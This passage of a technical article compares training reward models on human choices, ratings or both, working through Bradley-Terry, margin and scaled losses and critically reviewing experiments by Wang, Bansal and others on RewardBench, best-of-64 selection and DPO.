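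The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair, and it does not restrict how strength varies from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the model must be wrong because the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, but the model does not require them to.

Their most direct experiment compared models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right in 44 and training on choices in 16. Both methods could be right because labellers had no preference in some cases. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have exaggerated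 the difference.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied simulated labels. Training on the model's exact score differences raised the average score 50 per cent more than training on its choices did. This measures the benefit of knowing exactly how strongly one response is preferred to another, information that human labellers do not provide.

The third experiment used the human data to train a full chatbot:

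| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the labeller's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreed where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreed where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Won against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An AI model classified the differences as substance or style. Training on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory. But agreement with labellers was barely above chance for both methods, and the researchers give no margins of error. The advantage also depended on the training settings. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, agreement was 65 per cent for training on amounts and 50 per cent for training on choices. With a stronger penalty, it was 34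 per cent for both.

### Does money measure strength?

The proof that stated amounts lead to the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. That is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a dollar is usually worth more to a poorer person. The low-income students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant could offer the least money for that information. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation corrects for differences in wealth, but it also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The data are too limited to test that assumption, because they come from only five labellers, who agreed with one another about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set.

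The labellers also never paid. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005). Across its 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two.

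If labellers overstate some amounts more than others, they could change which model comes out best. They might, for example, name generous sums for safety improvements because that seems the responsible answer, and more realistic sums for better style. Overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, since doubling them all leaves the best model unchanged.

### How far the impossibility reaches

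Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can *always* find the best model from choices alone, but their theorem does not establish how often a method will fail. In their experiment with three prompts, choices led to the preferred model in 83 per cent of cases. If most improvements are of similar value, counting wins will usually be good enough. If a model can improve on every prompt at once, there is no trade-off to get wrong. The researchers did find trade-offs in practice, since 27 per cent of the validation examples they tracked during a DPO run ended with a higher loss than they started with.

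Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger result: even with unlimited, noise-free choices, the selected model can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies available to it. In their example, one strategy comes second on all three prompts, while a rival comes first on two and last on the third. The rival wins on the Borda count, but the more consistent strategy can have the higher total value because it never fails badly. This too is a worst case, with values chosen to make the training method fail. They also cite a voting result suggesting that a small number of numerical judgments, such as flags on especially poor responses, can remove most of the possible loss. Developers might therefore need to measure strength of preference for only a fraction of their pairs.

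### Counting people or counting points

The case for choices is strongest when labellers use scales differently and the developer cannot correct for it. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses ratings from people who approve an item only if it passes a personal threshold. Someone who approves both essays in a pair, or neither, reveals nothing about which is better, so ranking them requires a person whose threshold lies between the two. Finding that person may take many ratings, whereas people comparing the essays state the order directly. The result is about coarse ratings, and the paper cites other research that found advantages for ratings on continuous scales.

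Ratings are more useful than choices when the stakes are much higher for a minority of people or on a few prompts. Without knowing how strongly people prefer one response, a developer cannot tell a harmless difference in taste from an error that ruins a response for one person in three. Asking the same three labellers to choose between A and B again would not explain why labeller 3 gave A a 1. The developer could instead have all three rate the same few reference responses, including one that is plainly useless. If labeller 3 gives low ratings to responses that the others consider average, the 1 probably reflects how labeller 3 uses the scale, and the majority's choice of A deserves more trust. If labeller 3's ratings of the reference responses match the others', the developer should reread response A to find out what the other two missed or did not mind.

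## Training a reward model on choices, ratings or both

The labeller in the earlier example rates response A 6 and response B 5 but chooses B. A reward model trained on the choice learns to score B higher, and one trained on the ratings learns to score A higher. A developer with both labels can train on both, but must decide how much weight to give each when they conflict.

### How each loss moves the scores

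Training changes scores in the direction that lowers the loss, and the steeper the loss, the harder the push. The loss for the choice is

−log σ(r_B − r_A)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. This loss pushes B's score up and A's down with equal force. The force is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected. If the model scores both responses 5.5, the force is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 if B is already 2 points ahead and rises to 0.88 if B is 2 points behind. It never quite reaches zero, so if this were the only pair, the gap would keep growing slowly for as long as training lasted.

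The loss for the ratings is

(r_A − 6)² + (r_B − 5)²

If both scores start at 5.5, this loss raises A's score to 6 and lowers B's to 5. If both start at 0, it raises both, because both are too low. The choice would still lower A's score, since it contains no information about how good either response is.

A developer can also add the two losses, with a weight λ on the choice:

(r_A − 6)² + (r_B − 5)² − λ log σ(r_B − r_A)

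The scores that minimise this sum are:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 5.75 |

The choice raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two always add up to 11. The ratings set that sum, and λ determines which response scores higher. No value of λ is neutral, because its effect depends on the rating scale. If the developer rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, as Bansal and colleagues do, the scores tie at λ = 1/3 instead of 2.

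With λ at 1, the choice changes the scores most when the ratings are close. Suppose B, rated 5, also beat response C, also rated 5. Taken alone, that pair would end up with scores of 5.20 for B and 4.80 for C. A win over response D, rated 2, would raise B's score only from 5 to 5.02.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response usually appears in only one comparison, so a real reward model has to predict its score from features it shares with other responses. If the choice of B was a slip, labels on similar responses will mostly outweigh it. But if labellers regularly choose longer responses without rating them higher, a model trained on the choices will learn to favour length, while one trained on the ratings will not.

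### When the level of a score matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good ones. Any training method that preserves the order would then work, including an ordinary binary classifier. The right order is enough for best-of-n sampling, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

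Neither use requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a choice-trained reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on the language model, rather than reading its raw scores as absolute values. Sun and colleagues also propose asking labellers to compare responses to different prompts. This would link the scores for a poem and a recipe, for example, which comparisons within one prompt cannot do.

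The absolute level of a score matters to a developer who wants to discard every response below a certain quality. Wang and colleagues found that their regression models' scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, like the ratings, so a score of 3 still meant "mostly helpful". Their best choice-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. That model had started as a regression model, but its later training on choices did nothing to keep its scores on the original scale.

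### Using the strength of a preference

Labellers sometimes say how much better the chosen response is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, this strength m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". There are two simple ways to include it in the Bradley-Terry loss. The *margin loss*, which Meta's researchers introduced with their Llama 2 models in 2023, subtracts m from the gap between the chosen response's score, r_c, and the rejected response's score, r_r:

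−log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

The *scaled loss*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole loss by m:

−m log σ(r_c − r_r)

The margin loss uses m as a distance between scores, so a "much better" response should score at least about 3 points higher than the other response. In the scaled loss, m is a weight. One answer of "much better" counts as much as three identical answers of "slightly better", and the scores don't have to differ by any particular amount.

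Suppose a labeller called the chosen response much better, and the model scores it only 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang and colleagues see the high margin loss as a weakness, because the model already has the order right and the loss could push it away from a correct prediction. But what moves the scores is the slope of the loss, not its size, and in this case the slopes are nearly the same:

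| Lead of the chosen response | Push from plain loss | Push from margin loss (m = 3) | Push from scaled loss (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points ahead | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 point ahead | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 points behind | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The two losses differ more at the extremes. The margin loss keeps widening reward gaps that are already large. The scaled loss puts more weight on serious mistakes, where its gradient with respect to the reward gap can approach 3 in magnitude, while that of the margin loss never exceeds 1.

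The three losses also treat disagreement differently. If three labellers call B slightly better and a fourth calls A much better, the plain loss, which ignores strength, puts B ahead by 1.10 points. The scaled loss produces a tie because it counts the fourth label as three votes. The margin loss puts B ahead by 1.71 points, more than the plain loss does. Only the scaled loss gives the minority more influence for its stronger preference. Wang and colleagues' filter, though, would have discarded the fourth label as an outlier before training.

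Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to labelling errors, because labellers probably make more mistakes when the difference is slight. The scaled loss would also give correct but slight preferences less influence on training.

### Choices and ratings for the same responses

Comparisons of choices and ratings are hard to interpret when the two kinds of label come from different datasets. Wang and colleagues avoided this by collecting both for the same prompts and responses. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt and two responses, and checks whether the reward model gives the better response the higher score. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories, three of which are shown here:

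| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Choices, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain loss | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin loss | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
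| Regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. They also conclude that ratings and choices complement each other, because training on ratings first and choices second gave the best result. Extrapolating the change between those two stages raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024.

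The differences are too small to support a firm ranking. With 2,985 tasks, a score of 93 has a margin of error of about one point even if every task counts equally. The researchers also tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints for each, and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score. This selection inflates every method's score, by different amounts. The 0.7-point gain from adding choices could easily be partly due to chance.

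The training data were not perfectly matched either. The researchers trained the regression model for two passes over about 20,000 rated responses. They trained the choice models on 6,766 pairs, after removing those with no clear preference, and for only one pass because a second led to overfitting. The regression model may have done well partly because it could learn from responses that labellers found equally good.

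The order of training mattered. Training on choices first and ratings second gave a score of 92.2, lower than for ratings alone. The researchers suggest this is because the choice model's scores ran from about −35 to 5. A response with a score of −15 and a rating of 3 has a squared error of 324, so the second stage must first undo much of what the model learned in the first.

Real choices also did better than pairs made from ratings. In early trials, Wang and colleagues found converted pairs "comparatively lackluster" for Bradley-Terry training, and they suggest that labellers approach the task differently when they rate responses individually. In a later test, they trained the regression model further on pairs converted from the ratings it had already learned from. It scored 92.9, about the same as before, while real choices raised it to 93.7. The real choices added preferences between equally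 rated responses, separate judgments of how strong each preference was, and some choices of the lower-rated response. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

Removing doubtful labels seemed to help too. When the researchers kept the pairs on which labellers disagreed most, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the labels for each pair instead of the three most similar ones, it fell to 92.3. RewardBench always treats one response as better, so it can't show whether removing these labels makes the model overconfident when two responses are about equally good.

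These results are from 2024 and concern one base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared regression and Bradley-Terry training across many base models and found that regression performed much better. The gap was much smaller for the stronger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. Together with the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, this suggests that ratings help weaker models most.

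A higher RewardBench score does not guarantee a better chatbot. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train one chatbot with their best combined reward model and another with an older regression model. The first scored 58.6 on the Arena-Hard benchmark and the second scored 49.3. But the older reward model started from a different version of Llama, so the gap may have little to do with combining choices and ratings.

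### Picking the best of 64 responses

Bansal and colleagues tested how the format of the training labels affects the responses a user would see. They had too few human labels to train reward models, so they used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo: 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 choices for $600. They trained one reward model on the ratings by regression and another on the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

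For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In one test, they chose between the two responses. In the other, they rated each response separately, and the higher-rated one won. Ties counted as half a win.

| How the response was selected | Wins when people chose | Gain over random | Gain when people rated |
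|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the 64 | 33.9% | | |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices gave twice the gain of training on ratings when people evaluated outputs by choosing between them, but this advantage disappeared when people evaluated outputs by rating them. Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency.

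The human result is only suggestive. With 553 prompts, the 5.9-point difference between the two reward models has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, and the 0.7-point difference in the other test could easily be due to chance. Coarse ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they should have shrunk both gains, but the gain from training on ratings hardly changed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller kind of reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. They also converted the ratings into pairs and trained on those with the Bradley-Terry loss, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the loss:

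| Training labels | Loss | Wins when GPT-3.5-Turbo chose | Wins when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Bradley-Terry | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | Regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | Bradley-Terry | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The choice-trained model did better than the rating-trained model on the choosing test and worse on the rating test. Converting the ratings to pairs reduced the gap in each test by about a third, which suggests that most of the effect came from the labels rather than the loss function. These differences are close to the margin of error. The same AI model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any bias it had in one format could have affected both the labels and the results.

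### Why a test favours labels in its own format

Suppose a response's value in a choice is its general quality, Q, plus something that matters only when people compare responses, C, such as extra detail that stands out next to a thinner response. Its value in a rating is Q plus something that matters only when people rate responses separately, R, such as the absence of obvious flaws. Suppose also that Q, C and R vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

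When a reward model that has learned Q + C perfectly picks the highest of 64 responses, that response's Q + C is on average about 3.3 points above the mean, with Q and C each contributing 1.7 (after rounding). People who judge the response by choosing value all 3.3 points, while people who rate it value only the 1.7 from Q, because the reward model did not select for R. The reverse is true for a reward model trained on ratings. Each model therefore scores higher than the other on the test that matches its training labels, even though both select equally well for general quality.

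If the reward model that won one test reliably lost the other, that would be good evidence that labellers favour different qualities when choosing than when rating. Random error would not produce such a reversal, because a reward model cannot learn to predict whether a labeller happened to miss a sentence. If choices and ratings differed only by such errors, both reward models would learn the same order with different degrees of accuracy, and the more accurate one would tend to win both tests. The results reversed when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. With human judges, the advantage disappeared but did not reverse.

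Wang and colleagues' experiments with DPO show a similar pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on their labellers' choices and, separately, on pairs converted from ratings. AI models judged the results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How the AI judged | Before training | Trained on converted ratings | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Rated from 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |
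| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compared with another model's response | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Compared with another model's response | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |

The two kinds of training did almost equally well on the benchmark that used ratings, but training on choices did much better on the two that used comparisons. However, the researchers used MT-Bench to help select which version of each model to keep, which may have narrowed the difference on that benchmark.

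Training a reward model on the same kind of judgment it is tested on does not always help. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, yet regression on ratings did as well on it as training on choices. Many of its tasks, such as those in maths and coding, have a correct answer, so the format of the judgment may matter less. Wang and colleagues' labellers also gave ratings and choices in one sitting, which probably made the two more alike.

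### Choices for the order, ratings for the scale

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses choices to rank paintings and ratings to determine what the scores mean. The researchers use only the ratings on which experts agreed closely. For each category of painting and each quality, they look for two *anchor* paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those whose ratings varied least between experts. They leave out levels 1 and 5 because scores there can vary in only one direction. Depending on the data, this gives three to six anchors for every 50 paintings.

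The method then has three steps:

1. Elo updates the paintings' scores from the experts' choices, going through all the pairs 150 times.
2. After each pass, every anchor moves 15 per cent of the way back towards the score that matches its rating. An anchor that has drifted 200 points below its target rises by 30.
3. A final formula converts each Elo score q to the original scale from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

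The researchers fit a and b to the anchors from all categories and qualities together. The score is 3 when aq + b is 0 and about 3.9 when aq + b is 1. The formula never changes the order of the paintings, so if the experts mostly choose painting B but rate painting A higher, B will usually get the higher score, unless one of them is an anchor.

To check the result, the researchers replaced Elo with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, and kept the same anchors. The two methods gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.995) and agreed on 98.5 per cent of pairwise results. Their scores differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.282. The two methods produced similar distributions of scores in all 15 combinations of category and quality with anchors, but in only 8 without them. An appendix gives larger differences, from 0.343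 to 0.517, for the unanchored versions.

This convergence shows that the scores depend little on the choice of statistical method, but they could still be wrong because both methods use the same choices, anchors and final formula. A stronger test would leave some ratings that raters closely agreed on out of the anchor set and check how well the fused scores predict them.

Good anchors may also be scarce. All five experts gave the same rating to only 5.7 per cent of paintings. But looking for anchors takes relatively little time, since rating took the experts about 7 hours in total, compared with about 108 for choosing.

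The researchers used the fused scores as a standard for testing AI models and did not train a reward model on them. They did train one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on its own judgments of about 3,000 unlabelled paintings. Its rank correlation with the fused scores was 0.709 when they converted its choices into scores before training, and 0.557 when they trained it on its raw ratings. The fused scores come mostly from choices, so this test could have favoured the first method. But the first method also did better when the researchers compared both with the experts' plain average ratings. When one kind of label is much less reliable than the other, training on the more reliable kind can give better results even when the test uses the other kind.

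### What to do with both kinds of label

A developer who only needs to rank responses to the same prompt has some reason to train first on ratings and then on choices with the scaled loss, as Wang and colleagues did. Pairs converted from the same ratings are a poor substitute for choices in the second stage. If the developer also wants to reject responses below a fixed standard, it makes sense to keep the regression model for that, because later training on choices can destroy its scale.

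An alternative closer to the painting study is to train on all the choices and add the squared-error loss only for responses on which several labellers' ratings agree. The ratings would then set the scale without overriding the choice on most conflicting pairs. Nobody in these studies has tried this with chatbot responses, and it would work only if enough responses had several ratings.

A developer without separate judgments of strength could use the difference between the ratings as m, but this is reasonable only when the chosen response has the higher rating. For A and B it gives m = −1, so minimising the scaled loss would push B's score below A's without limit, reversing the labeller's choice. Equal ratings give m = 0, which removes the pair from training, although a choice adds most to the ratings when they are equal. The developer could instead give every pair with a recorded choice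 a weight of at least 1, or use the *willingness to pay* amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

Whatever the training method, the developer should test the result in both formats. If a new reward model wins only when people choose, it may have learned to favour what stands out in a comparison. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, as in the rating test, although they don't give scores. The most informative test cases are pairs like A and B, where the two labels conflict. New labellers could judge a few hundred such pairs in both formats. If they also choose B but rate A higher, the formats measure different things and the developer must decide which matters for the product. If they favour the same response in both formats, the original conflict was probably an error, and the new labels show which score to correct.
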